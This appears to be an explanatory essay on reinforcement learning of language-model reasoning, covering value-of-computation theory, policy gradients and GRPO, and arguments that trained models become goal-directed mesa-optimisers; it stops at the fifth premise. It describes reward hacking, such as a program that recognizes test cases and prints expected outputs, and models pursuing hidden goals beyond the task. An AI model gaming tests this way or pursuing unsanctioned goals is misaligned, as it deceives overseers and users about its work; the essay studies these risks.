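# Training AI systems how to think with reinforcement learning, and whether their reasoning becomes goal-directed

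## What it means to train a model to choose its own thoughts

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by reward. The program tries something, a scoring rule grades the result, and the training procedure adjusts the program to make whatever preceded a good grade more likely next time. For decades engineers used it mostly on outward behaviour, such as moves in a board game or commands to a robot's motors. Since about 2024, AI companies have also applied it to the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers a question. The grade still usually depends on the answer, but training also reinforces how the model reached it, including which ideas it tried, what it noted down and how long it kept going.

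Some researchers worry that a model rewarded for useful thoughts might come to choose thoughts for their results, and then go on to pursue aims that nobody gave it, perhaps where inspectors can't see. Judging this worry requires precise terms, because several different things can look like a model "thinking in order to get something".

### Policies, rewards and chains of thought

The usual mathematical picture is the Markov decision process, which Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, take as their starting point. At each moment the world is in some state. The learner, or agent, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. This repeats until an end state, and one run from start to end is an episode. The agent's policy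 is its rule for acting: for every state, it gives a probability to each available action. Training searches for a policy with a high value, which is the total reward the agent can expect from a state s onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

v(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E stands for the average over everything that might happen, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

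Language models fit this framework. A model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. So the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, the network is the policy, and an episode runs from the question to the end of the answer. Saying that a model "chooses" a token means only that the network computed the probabilities and the program drew that token.

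A chain of thought is the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. At first people got it with instructions such as "think step by step", and then developers began to train for it. Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, credits OpenAI's o1 with making reasoning models popular. DeepSeek-R1 followed about four months later, with a published recipe for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check whether the answer is right. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) note in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* that developers typically train these models with outcome rewards, which depend only on the final result. A bad argument that reaches the right answer therefore gets the same reward as a proof. The alternative is process reward, which scores the individual steps of the reasoning.

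### Thoughts as actions

An external action, such as sending a message or changing a file, changes something outside the system. A cognitive action is a choice about the system's own computation, such as what to work out next. A system's reasoning policy is the learned rule it uses to choose its cognitive actions.

Hanna and Corrado formalize the separation by adding a thought state and a set of thought actions to the standard reinforcement learning model. A thought action changes the thought state, leaves the world unchanged, and earns zero reward. At each step the policy looks at both states and picks either a thought action or an external action. A thought can therefore increase reward only indirectly, by leading to a better external action later. Each thought also delays that later reward by a step, so discounting slightly reduces its value. The model also assumes that the world doesn't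 change while the agent thinks, which Hanna and Corrado find reasonable for text and board games but problematic for driving. This assumption is starting to fail for language models too. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a feature that lets GPT-6 Astra continue reasoning while a tool is still running.

A model can also think without choosing an action. Before it produces probabilities for the next token, the network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, across many layers, and it can work things out there without writing them down. This is called latent reasoning. Hanna and Corrado similarly distinguish thinking as a computation inside the policy from thinking as an action the policy selects. Training can directly raise the probability of a written token because the model sampled it from a set of options with known probabilities. Activations aren't sampled, so training changes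 them indirectly, by adjusting the weights that produce them, and only to the extent that those weights affected the probability of the rewarded tokens.

Suppose a model is asked how many pairs of positive whole numbers have squares that differ by 105. It could use trial and error, taking the larger number to be 11, then 12, then 13, and checking each time whether subtracting 105 from its square leaves another square. Or it could factor. A difference of squares equals the sum of the two numbers times their difference, so each way of writing 105 as a product of two numbers gives one pair, and there are four: 1 × 105, 3 × 35, 5 × 21 and 7 × 15. Trial and error finds three pairs by 19 but doesn't find the fourth until 53, so a model that gives up at 40 wrongly answers "three".

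This small problem involves four kinds of cognitive choice, and the first is what to attend to. In text, the model can write "this is a difference of squares", which affects everything it writes afterwards. In activations, the choice happens at every token without being written down, because transformers, the networks behind most current language models, have attention layers that give some earlier tokens more weight than others. With tools, the model chooses which file to open. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, the effort setting for Claude, Anthropic's model, governs how many files Claude reads and how much it verifies, as well as how long it thinks.

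The model can take its next step in several ways. It can write "try 11" or "list the factors". It may also take small steps inside its activations, such as computing that 3 divides 105 while producing a single token. It can call a tool to run a ten-line program that tests every number up to 60. It can also give part of the task to another model. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as trained to divide work among subagents running in parallel.

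A model can also store information in all three places. Whatever it writes stays in its context window, the stretch of text it can refer to, which Anthropic's *Context windows* likens to a working memory. Writing "11 and 4 work" is therefore a way of remembering it. In a transformer, the internal results computed at earlier tokens also remain available to later ones, so a model can carry forward something it never wrote. Tools can store information too. In September 2025, Anthropic announced one that lets Claude create, read, update and delete files that persist between conversations. Hanna and Corrado trace this use of memory to work from 2001, in which a reinforcement learner had extra actions for writing to a memory and received the memory's contents as input.

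Finally, the model can choose when to stop thinking. When it reasons in text, it stops by producing a token that closes the reasoning and opens the answer. When it uses tools, it may stop by making a call that submits the result or by asking the user a question. An ordinary transformer has little room to make this choice within its activations, because every token passes through the same number of layers, though designers can build networks that loop.

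The effect of reward is also easiest to see in how soon a model stops thinking. De Sabbata and colleagues sampled four chains of thought for each question and scored each chain by how much it raised the model's probability of the right answer, minus a penalty for length. This score adapts an older idea, the value of computation, which is the benefit of further thinking minus the resources it uses. They discarded the chains that scored below the average for their question and trained the model to imitate the rest. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the average chain was 146 tokens long, against 215 for a comparable method that rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy was 63.5% against 61.9%, a difference within the margin of error, so the model had learned to stop sooner without a measurable loss of accuracy.

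Tool use slightly blurs the line between cognitive choices and external actions. A model that opens a file to think better is taking an external action for a cognitive purpose, and saving a note to disk changes something outside the model. It therefore makes sense to count tool calls as external actions, while remembering that some of them serve only the model's thinking.

### Three reasons for the same move

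Consequentialist reasoning means choosing an option because of its predicted results. It is easy to attribute this reasoning to a model that doesn't use it, because reinforcement learning itself selects behavior by its results. If factoring led to right answers in training, training made factoring more likely, but this doesn't show whether the finished model predicts any results when it faces a new problem.

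Suppose the model sees the 105 problem and immediately factors. This may be a reward-shaped habit, a way of thinking that persists because it was rewarded and that involves no prediction of results when it is used. During training, chains that began by factoring differences of squares tended to earn reward, so the pattern now triggers the method. Giving up can also be a habit. Habit is enough to explain the shorter chains in the experiment by De Sabbata and colleagues, because the length penalty applied during training and nothing in the procedure made the model estimate, when it stopped, whether another line would be worth its length.

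Or the model may be doing within-task planning, which is consequentialist reasoning aimed only at success in the present task. It represents, in text or in activations, that trial might go on for an unknown length of time while factoring will end after four products, and it picks factoring because of that comparison. If it had started with trial, it would drop the method at around 30 because the prospects looked poor, and switch to something better instead of answering "three".

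The remaining possibility is a beyond-task goal, which the system pursues across tasks or after the current one ends. For example, a model might aim to be used as widely as possible. It would work out that correct answers serve this aim, plan accordingly, do the factoring, and answer "four".

The model produces the same output in all three cases but for different reasons, and we can distinguish the reasons only by changing the situation. If we replace 105 with a six-hundred-digit number that cryptographers constructed so that nobody can factor it, a model with the simple habit starts factoring anyway, while a planner sees that the attempt is hopeless and doesn't begin. This test is weaker than it looks, because training might also have instilled the habit of not factoring enormous numbers. With enough habits like this, a model will act like a planner on every problem that resembles its training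 problems. Only unfamiliar problems can reveal the difference, and it is hard to know what is unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet.

A goal that extends beyond the current task is even harder to detect from outside. Doing the task well usually serves such a goal, so an observer can't tell from good work whether the model has one. Better evidence comes from cases where pursuing the goal means giving up something on the current task for a later gain, such as when the model spends effort on a note in its memory files that doesn't help with the current problem. Even then, if training ran over linked tasks and rewarded note-keeping, the model could be writing the note out of habit rather than to pursue a goal.

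A chain of thought that says "factoring will be quicker" doesn't necessarily show that the model compared the methods. Training may have rewarded that string of tokens, and the actual selection may have happened in the activations before the model wrote any of it. Reward hacking, which means gaining reward in a way the designers did not intend, doesn't necessarily show goal-directed reasoning either. A model can do it by planning (it looks for the answer key) or by habit (it says "four" because the answer was so often four).

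The grades can also nest, since a model may plan out of habit because planning was rewarded. A choice's grade depends on the model's reason for making it at the time, so the same model may factor by habit on an easy problem and plan its approach to a hard one.

### What current models decide for themselves

Some commercial models already make these choices. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide for software developers, Claude decides on each request whether to think and how much. Developers can set an effort level, which Anthropic calls "soft guidance". Claude almost always thinks at the default level, high, but skips thinking on simple tasks at low. Asking it in the prompt to think hard also has an effect. The only firm limit is a cap on total output, and Claude decides how to divide that between thinking and the answer. One exception is Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November,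 which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists as a model whose thinking nobody can switch off, though its depth still adapts.

OpenAI describes much the same arrangement in its current guide to reasoning models. Effort settings range from none to max, though some models support only part of that range. At any setting, the models use fewer tokens on simple tasks. A response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

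Models have less control over their own context. When a conversation grows long, OpenAI offers compaction, which replaces earlier material with a shorter item that keeps the key state and reasoning. The developer sets the length that triggers compaction or requests it directly, so the model doesn't choose when it happens. The item is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". From GPT-5.6 on, OpenAI's models also receive their available reasoning from earlier turns by default, but developers never see the raw text. A thought can therefore influence work several turns later without the developer being able to read it. Claude's memory files give the model more discretion because it writes them itself, and they are kept in storage that the developer controls and can open.

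This documentation doesn't show which of the three grades applies. "Decides whether to think" could equally well describe a calculation or a habit triggered by questions that look hard. The companies also disclose little about the training behind this behavior. OpenAI states that it trained GPT-6 Astra to complete tasks in fewer tokens with fewer retries, and its safety overview mentions grading during reinforcement learning, but neither statement shows whether the reward included a length penalty like the one De Sabbata and colleagues used.

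The question is which reasons operate in a model after reward has shaped its thinking, and whether more such training pushes it from habit towards planning, and from planning towards goals that outlast the task. Formal theory can establish when reward favours thinking at all. Conceptual arguments address what kind of thinker results, in particular whether training produces mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that themselves search among options by some objective, possibly a different one from the training objective. These arguments need checking against real networks. Small networks are the easiest to examine internally, and researchers can look in them for a representation of the future. Researchers mostly have to test larger models from outside, by changing the situation and watching what the models do. To judge how far a chain of thought can serve as evidence, they need to measure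 its monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict or identify the relevant properties of a model's behaviour from what can be observed. Reports on frontier models cover the systems people care about most, but under the least controlled conditions. The results of training meant to prevent the problem are evidence about what causes it, as well as about whether the prevention works.

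## The formal theory of how reward selects thoughts

The theory of choosing thoughts is several decades older than reasoning models. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces it to 1968, when Matheson applied the theory of information value to thinking itself. In this theory, the value of a computation is how much the agent can expect it to improve a decision. I. J. Good independently proposed the same idea as a way for chess programs to decide which lines to examine. Russell and Wefald then expressed it as a formula in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) and related writings, and most later work builds on their version.

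### The value of a computation

Suppose an agent has to pick one of several options and is unsure what each is worth. If it stops thinking now, it takes the option with the highest expected worth under its present beliefs, b. If it first carries out a computation c, it will end up with new beliefs b′, which it can't know in advance, and it may pick differently. The value of computation is the average improvement minus the cost:

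VOC(c, b) = E[max U(b′)] − max U(b) − cost(c)

Here max U(b) is the expected utility of the best option under beliefs b, and E averages over the beliefs the computation might produce.

Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.6, and option B gives 1 or 0 with equal chance. B's expected reward is 0.5, so an agent that doesn't think takes A and gets 0.6. If the agent first runs a computation that reveals B's reward, it can take B when that reward is 1 and A when it is 0. Its expected reward is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, an improvement of 0.2. If running the computation reduces the reward by 0.02, its net value is 0.18 and it is worth doing. If it reduces the reward by 0.25, its net value is −0.05, so the agent should take A at once.

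All of the 0.2 comes from the cases where the agent changes its mind. If A were worth 1, the same computation would reveal just as much about B but have no value, because no result could improve the choice. A thought's value therefore depends on which options are available, and in an example from Hay and colleagues, this changes which thought is best. A risky option is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and a safer one is worth 0.25 or 1.75, each with equal chance, and checking either subtracts 0.2 from the agent's utility. If the agent also has a fallback worth 0, it does best to check the risky option first, since the safer one beats the fallback whatever a check reveals. If the fallback is worth 1, it does best to check the safer option first.

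Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, outlines Russell and Wefald's ideal rule, which is to keep doing the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, then act. A shortsighted version of the rule, in which the agent values each computation as though it were the last, can go wrong. Suppose A is worth 0.8, and B's worth is the sum of two hidden parts, each equally likely to be 0.5 or 0. Looking at one part leaves B's expected worth at 0.75 or 0.25, both below 0.8, so a single look seems worthless. But there is a one-in-four chance that B is worth 1, and two looks would reveal it. If each look lowers the payoff by 0.01 and the agent takes the second only when the first goes well, its expected payoff is 0.835, against 0.8 for acting at once. Hay and colleagues prove that the shortsighted rule never calls for more thinking when the best possible rule would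 stop. It tends to stop too early, because the agent may need several computations in a row to change its mind.

### Thinking as a sequence of decisions

To value whole chains of thought, we can treat thinking as a Markov decision process in its own right. In the meta-level decision process that Hay and colleagues define, the state is what the agent has learned from its computations so far, which fixes its beliefs. The actions are the computations still available, plus one that stops. Each computation costs a fixed amount c. Stopping ends the process and pays the expected worth of whichever option looks best at that point. If N is the number of computations, the value of a policy for thinking is

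V = E[worth of the option chosen − c × N]

The best policy therefore performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for each computation. In the example where A is worth 0.6, perfect information is worth 0.2, so with a penalty of 0.02 the limit is ten computations. In a single case the number can be much higher. If the agent is weighing two hypotheses and the evidence keeps balancing out, its beliefs are the same after a hundred computations as after two, so if continuing was right after two, it is still right after a hundred.

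Finding the best policy often takes too much computation. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) derives hardness results (roughly, evidence that no efficient general method exists) for three settings that most practical systems would have to handle. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) describes an infinite regress, in which deciding whether to think also takes time, so the agent must decide how long to spend on that decision too. One response is to precompile parts of the calculation, so that the system can quickly estimate the effect of a computation when it needs to. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) describes a method of this kind by Russell and Wefald.

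Another response is to learn the policy from experience, as *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) does. Its program estimates three benefits for each available computation: the benefit if the agent acted immediately afterwards, the benefit of knowing everything, and the benefit of knowing everything relevant to that computation. The true benefit lies between the first two, so the program takes a weighted average of all three and subtracts a weighted cost. It then runs the computation with the highest total, or stops if no total is positive. Training means finding the weights that bring the most reward over thousands of simulated episodes.

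They tried this on three kinds of problem:

- **When to stop.** The agent gathered evidence for a yes-or-no prediction. The learned policy scored at most 5.19% below the optimum.
- **What to think about.** The agent divided its thinking among two to five options. The learned policy reached 99.1% of the optimum, scoring 0.6535 against 0.6596. The shortsighted rule scored 0.60, and thinking for as long as possible scored 0.20.
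- **How to plan.** The agent chose a path through a branching tree. The learned policy reached 98.4% of the optimum, though Callaway and colleagues could compute the optimum only for trees two or three levels high. On trees of up to six levels the evidence is that it beat the other methods they tried.

These results depend heavily on what the designers built in. A general-purpose deep reinforcement learner without the three estimates scored 0.58 on the problem with several options after more than 200,000 training episodes, slightly worse than the shortsighted rule. The method also assumes that the agent has an exact model of how its own computations work.

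The learned policies are consequentialist by design, because the program estimates what each computation would achieve before running it, and reward only adjusts the weights in that estimate. But the theory describes good choices about what to think, regardless of the mechanism that makes them. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) reviews studies that apply the theory to people, including one that treats the feeling of almost knowing something as a signal to keep searching one's memory.

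When De Sabbata and colleagues carried the value of computation over to language models, they put the calculation in a different place. Written out, the score that their training program gives a chain of thought z, for a question x with right answer y, is

log π(y | x, z) − log π(y | x) − 0.1 × (number of tokens in z)

where π is the probability the model gives to the answer. The program can compute this only once the chain exists, and only because it has the right answer. A model deciding whether to continue its reasoning has neither the finished chain nor the answer. The value of computation is part of the grading here, and we would need other evidence to say that the model computes anything like it.

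### Why a learner would start to think

Hanna and Corrado analyze thinking without assuming that the agent has beliefs or makes predictions. In their model, the thought MDP, let s be the world state, τ the thought state, and τ′ the thought state that a thought action leads to. The same policy may behave differently in the same world state depending on τ, so we can regard it as a bundle of sub-policies, one for each thought state. For a language model, the thought state is the text so far that the grader will ignore, and any token that adds to it is a thought action. (A charge for length slightly breaks the rule that thoughts earn zero reward.)

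The theory assumes that each thought action leads to one definite thought state, that some reward is always within reach, and that no reward is negative. If rewards could be negative, an agent facing an unavoidable penalty might think forever to postpone it.

Their first result is that an optimal policy never thinks. If a policy had k thoughts before acting, its value would be γᵏ times what it would get by taking the same action immediately. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, three thoughts would lose 27% of the value.

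So thinking pays only for a policy that isn't optimal yet. To show when it pays, Hanna and Corrado use policy iteration, an idealized form of training that repeats two steps. It computes the value v of every state under the current policy. Then, in each state, it switches to the choice with the highest value, assuming that the old policy takes over afterwards. A thought wins this comparison only if

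γ v(s, τ′) > the value of every external action available in (s, τ)

The right-hand side includes the action that the old policy would have taken, so the new thought state must be worth more than the old one. Suppose the agent can expect a return of 0.5 from its present thought state and 0.8 from another. With γ at 0.9, switching is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Policy iteration selects the thought if the best external action is worth 0.6, but selects the action if it is worth 0.75.

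In this sense, a thought amounts to a step of policy improvement, because the agent then acts on a better policy in that state than it otherwise would have. If training selects several thoughts in a row, each one improves the policy further, and the chain ends when another thought would add less value than the delay would remove. This trade-off resembles the value of computation, but policy iteration makes the comparison, and the agent may simply follow the resulting policy. Hanna and Corrado note that their model has no forward prediction or search.

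Whether thinking emerges depends on the policy that training starts from. If the policy behaved identically in every thought state, no thought could help, so training would select none. Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a corridor of ten positions, a goal at one end and two thought states. At first the agent walks away from the goal in one thought state and toward it in the other. After one round of policy iteration, an agent that starts in the first thought state thinks, which switches it to the second, and then walks to the goal. After four rounds it no longer thinks when it is near the goal. After ten it never thinks, because it has learned the right move in both thought states.

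Real training learns from samples, so the starting point also matters because the model has to produce the useful thought by chance. If it produces the thought 10% of the time and then succeeds half the time, it succeeds by that route 5% of the time. That is better than acting directly if acting directly works 1% of the time. Hanna and Corrado prove that under a condition of this form, thought actions lower an upper bound on how hard the problem is to learn.

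They also trained a small transformer to show this. The network first learned to imitate an agent that wandered around a five-by-five grid, sometimes outputting "A" and heading for the lower right corner, and sometimes outputting "B" and heading for the upper left. They then rewarded the network only for visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left. It learned much faster when it could output the letters than when they blocked the letters, and networks without the pretraining never learned the task. The trained network outputs "A", walks to the lower right, outputs "B" and walks to the upper left. The letters could be subgoals in a plan, but they could equally be cues that set off walks the network already knew.

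For language models, Hanna and Corrado tested only the precondition, that being in a different thought state raises the chance of success. They asked eleven open models from five families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, to add five four-digit numbers. When the models had to answer straight away, none got more than 7.2% right. When the prompt already contained the running totals, so that only one addition remained, accuracy rose in every model, to between 28.5% and 96.1%. Llama-2-7b went from 0% to 48.8%.

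This fits the theory, but it is a fairly weak test. The experimenters supplied correct thoughts, so the models had less arithmetic left to do. The experiment doesn't show how often the models would have produced those totals themselves. Hanna and Corrado predict that reinforcement learning would make these models think more, but they didn't train them that way.

Language models probably would not stop thinking altogether, as the corridor agent does. The proof that optimal policies never think assumes that the policy can contain the right action for every state. But a network that does a fixed amount of computation per token may be unable to add five numbers in one step, however long it trains. Delay may also carry no penalty. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) analyzes outcome reward with γ equal to 1, where an optimal policy can think for any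 length of time unless the designers penalize length.

### How training credits a thought

Developers usually train reasoning models with policy gradients, a method that estimates which small change to the network's weights would raise expected reward fastest. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model writes the text y, thoughts and answer together, in response to question x, and let R(y) be the reward for that text. The expected reward J is a sum over all possible texts:

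J = Σ π(y | x) R(y)

The reward for a given text doesn't depend on the weights, so a change in the weights affects J only through π. The gradient, written ∇, is the list of slopes with respect to each weight. Since ∇log π equals ∇π divided by π, we can replace ∇π with π ∇log π:

∇J = Σ π(y | x) R(y) ∇log π(y | x) = E[R(y) ∇log π(y | x)]

This is an average over texts that the model itself produces, so a program can estimate it by sampling some. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens:

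∇J = E[R(y) × Σₜ ∇log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)]

Even if the reward R depends only on the final answer, it multiplies the terms for the thoughts too. We can subtract a baseline from R without changing the average gradient, because the probabilities of all texts sum to 1 and so can't all rise together. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better a text did than the baseline.

Consider a single choice. In the earlier problem about squares that differ by 105, let the model begin with "factor" with probability p and with "try 11" otherwise. Let q₁ be its success rate after "factor" and q₂ its success rate after "try 11". Then J = p q₁ + (1 − p) q₂. The network produces p from a raw score for "factor", and the slope of J with respect to that score is

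p(1 − p)(q₁ − q₂)

With p at 0.2, q₁ at 0.9 and q₂ at 0.4, the slope is 0.08, so training makes factoring more likely. The last term, q₁ − q₂, is the benefit of one thought over the other. Because the program draws the opening at random, comparing openings on the same question works like a randomized experiment. Credit therefore goes, on average, to thoughts that cause reward.

The slope also depends on how often the model already produces the thought. If p is 0.001, the slope falls to about 0.0005, and if the model never produces the thought, the slope is zero no matter how good the thought would be. The success rates depend on what the model does next. If it can't multiply, factoring won't help it, and training may teach it to avoid factoring.

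### A worked example with four answers

DeepSeek introduced a common version of the method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that GRPO saves memory by not using a second network to estimate the baseline. The program samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

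Suppose the model answers a question four times. Each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus 0.001 for each token it contains. The mean score is 0.315, and the standard deviation is about 0.578 using the formula in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026).

| Answer | Tokens | Score | Advantage | Advantage with no length charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 0.96 | 1.12 | 1 |
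| Right | 200 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1 |
| Wrong | 100 | −0.10 | −0.72 | −1 |
| Wrong | 400 | −0.40 | −1.24 | −1 |

Each answer's advantage then multiplies the gradient for every token in that answer. *DRACO* (2026) describes the effect: a positive advantage makes a token more likely in its context, a negative one makes it less likely, and a zero advantage leaves its probability unchanged. A token the model was already almost certain to write can't become much more likely, so most of the change falls on tokens where the model could easily have written something else.

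Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences when the scores are close together. Suppose all four answers had been right, at the same lengths, so that the scores were 0.96, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.60. The 400-token answer would get an advantage of about −1.57, a stronger push downward than the wrong answer of the same length gets in the table. Without a length penalty, all four would score the same and the model would learn nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the division generally gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. It also describes a proposal to drop the division, which has the drawback of giving less weight to hard questions where the model could learn a lot from a rare success.

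### Equal credit, whatever the token says

With a pure outcome reward, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* proves this and observes that if one step in the middle was responsible for success, training reinforces the filler around it as much as the step itself. Suppose a right answer to the 105 problem spends most of its tokens on trial and error before it switches to factoring. In the last column of the table, the trial and error and the factoring both get an advantage of 1. If a wrong answer factors correctly and then miscounts the products, its factoring gets −1.

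*TACO* (2026) divides an answer that uses a code tool into the reasoning before the call, the code, and the reasoning after it. Here too, the outcome reward gives all three the same credit, so it can't separate the call's contribution from whether the answer was right overall.

This is compatible with the formula for p, which describes an average. Filler that makes no difference appears about as often in right answers as in wrong ones, so over many samples the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel, while factoring appears more often in right answers. In any one update, though, the probabilities of useless tokens rise or fall along with those of useful ones. Even with unlimited samples, credit would depend on a thought's effect rather than its truth, so training would reinforce a false statement that reliably led the model to the right answer.

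The software implementation also affects how much each token counts. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), the original GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer separately, whereas most software libraries average over all the tokens in the group. A token in a 40-token answer has ten times the weight of a token in a 400-token answer under the original rule, but the same weight under the libraries' rule, which gives the long answer more total influence than the short one.

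Several recent methods divide credit more finely. *DRACO* gives each step of a long task its own advantage. In *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, the final result determines whether training makes the tokens more or less likely, but the strength of the update varies from token to token. Process reward goes further by scoring the steps themselves.

### Where the prediction is made

The mathematics supports the claim that reward selects thoughts for their effect on reward, given what the model already does, but this doesn't imply that the trained model represents that effect. The expected reward J depends on the network only through the probabilities it gives to tokens. So if a network that plans and a network that follows habits give the same probabilities on every training question, they have the same expected reward, though they might respond differently to further training.

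There is some reason to expect a trained model to predict which approach will work. If the questions vary too much for any manageable set of habits to cover, a model that makes such estimates should earn more reward than one that doesn't. But training may not find that model. In the experiments by Callaway and colleagues, policies built around explicit estimates came close to the optimum, while a general-purpose learner with far more practice did not.

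The theory gives even less support to the idea that a model will acquire goals beyond its task. The reward R covers one episode, so if a model saves a note that helps only with a task outside the episode, the tokens that produced the note get no credit for that help. If the reward includes a length penalty, the note slightly lowers R. The equations therefore give no direct reason for such a goal to develop, but they don't exclude it, since it needn't lower the reward. Designers also choose how long an episode is, and if they join both tasks into one episode and add up the rewards, the note gets credit.

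## Arguments that learned thinking becomes goal-directed, and their critics

In December 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published an essay on how to build capable machines that don't pursue goals. He imagined a machine called Arthur overseen by a person called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. This procedure includes no target for how the world should end up.

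Christiano saw a problem with this design. Hugh's ratings are hard to predict, so Arthur has to choose which calculations to do, and it might do a calculation because it expects the result to improve its prediction. Arthur would then be using consequentialist reasoning about its cognitive actions, even though its external actions followed approval. This matters because Hugh may mistakenly give a high rating to an action he doesn't understand, and a system that looks for whatever he would rate highly might find such actions and take them. Christiano proposed letting approval govern the internal steps as well.

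He also pointed out that neither goals nor approval can explain every step. A program moves a number from one storage slot to another because that is the next instruction. A system may also follow a rule of thumb without considering what the rule is for. So if a trained system does choose thoughts for their results, it does so at some level between the single instruction and the finished answer, and developers who look only at outward behavior may not notice. In 2014 Christiano thought that a search that judged candidate systems only by their behavior could find goal-directed systems but would struggle to find approval-directed ones. He later withdrew that conclusion.

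### From useful thoughts to goals

The general argument that reinforcement learning produces goal-directed thinkers has five premises. The thought "How will this be scored?", which a model writes before it answers, can illustrate all five.

1. *Training selects thoughts for their results.*

The mathematics of policy gradients supports the argument that learned thinking becomes goal-directed. Suppose users ask for short programs, and the training procedure runs three tests on each program. If the model first thinks about how the program will be scored, it passes 70% of the time, and otherwise it passes 50% of the time. If it currently has this thought in 5% of its answers, the slope of the expected pass rate with respect to the thought's log-odds is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.2, or about 0.01. That is small but positive, so training makes the thought more common. The formula has no term for why the thought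 helped, so training reinforces the thought whether it reminded the model to handle empty inputs, which the user also wants, or led it to write a program that recognizes the three test cases and prints the expected outputs.

2. *Choosing thoughts well across new problems favors foresight over fixed habits.*

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give a simple model of why this might be so. They measure the work of finding a good policy in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates. Training has P bits to spend on N kinds of problem, and each kind needs its own policy. If training spends everything on habits, each kind of problem gets P/N bits. Alternatively, training can spend f(x) bits on building a system that does x bits of searching for itself whenever it meets a problem. Each kind of problem then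 gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and a planner that contributes 20 bits per problem takes 400 bits to build. With ten kinds of problem, habits provide 100 bits for each and the planner provides 80 (its 20 plus a tenth of the remaining 600), so habits are better. With a hundred kinds, habits provide 10 bits and the planner provides 26, so the planner is better. The two are equal at twenty kinds.

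Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its most doubtful assumption is that every kind of problem needs a completely different policy. Factoring works on every difference of squares, so one method can solve many problems. Tic-tac-toe needs no planner, because a few rules give perfect play. Chess and Go are harder to reduce to rules, and in 2019 the best programs for them combined learned rules of thumb with a hand-written search procedure. Their success is evidence that search is useful in such games, but not that training would have produced it.

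Simplicity might also favor goal-directed thinking. A general method for solving mazes takes less space to write down than a list of every turn in a long maze. So if training tends to find simple networks, it might produce a maze-solver even when it has only ever used one maze. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to be easier for a system that can store intermediate results. A reasoning model can store them in its chain of thought. But they expect a penalty on computing time to favor habits, because training then works out useful rules in advance instead of leaving the system to find them. A penalty on the length of the chain of thought is roughly a penalty on computing time.

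3. *Further training improves a crude planner.*

Byrnes, in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), claims that if reinforcement learning produces a crude planner, it will probably keep improving it, because planning ahead often earns more reward. The difficulty is getting the crude planner in the first place. A planner has to generate options, predict their results and compare them. Training changes the weights in small steps. If none of these parts raises reward without the others, no series of small improvements leads to a planner. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem reachability.

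Reachability is a serious obstacle for a network that starts from random weights. It is probably a smaller one for a language model, which has already learned to predict human writing, including many passages in which people weigh options. Such a model can produce passable plans before reinforcement learning begins. Researchers have had to look inside networks to find out whether the plans a model writes determine its choices.

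4. *The planner's objective need only match reward in training.*

Training scores only what a system does, so systems that use different objectives to decide what to do can earn the same reward. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, developers reward a system for reaching doors in mazes, and every door in training happens to be red. A system that aims for doors and a system that aims for red things earn the same reward. They behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. Similarly, a model trained to write programs might aim for programs that work, programs that pass the tests, or whatever gets a high score. If the tests are thorough, these aims all earn the same reward in training.

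One reason to expect training to produce the wrong objective is that many objectives fit the training data and only one of them is intended. Another is that a closely related objective can take less computation to pursue. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but a child who cared only about that would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of having children twenty years later. Because stubbing a toe hurts, children can learn to avoid it without that calculation.

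The counting argument is weakened by the fact that training doesn't draw objectives at random. If the intended objective is also simple, or the model already represents it well from reading human text, training may find it first. More varied training would also rule out some wrong objectives, as blue doors would in the maze. Hubinger and colleagues say that no complete theory yet predicts when the learned objective will diverge from the intended one, and they point out that ruling out wrong objectives gets exponentially harder as the intended one gets more complex. An intended objective that takes 10 bits to describe has at most about a thousand simpler rivals, while one that takes 20 bits may have a million.

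5. *The same policy also picks external actions.*

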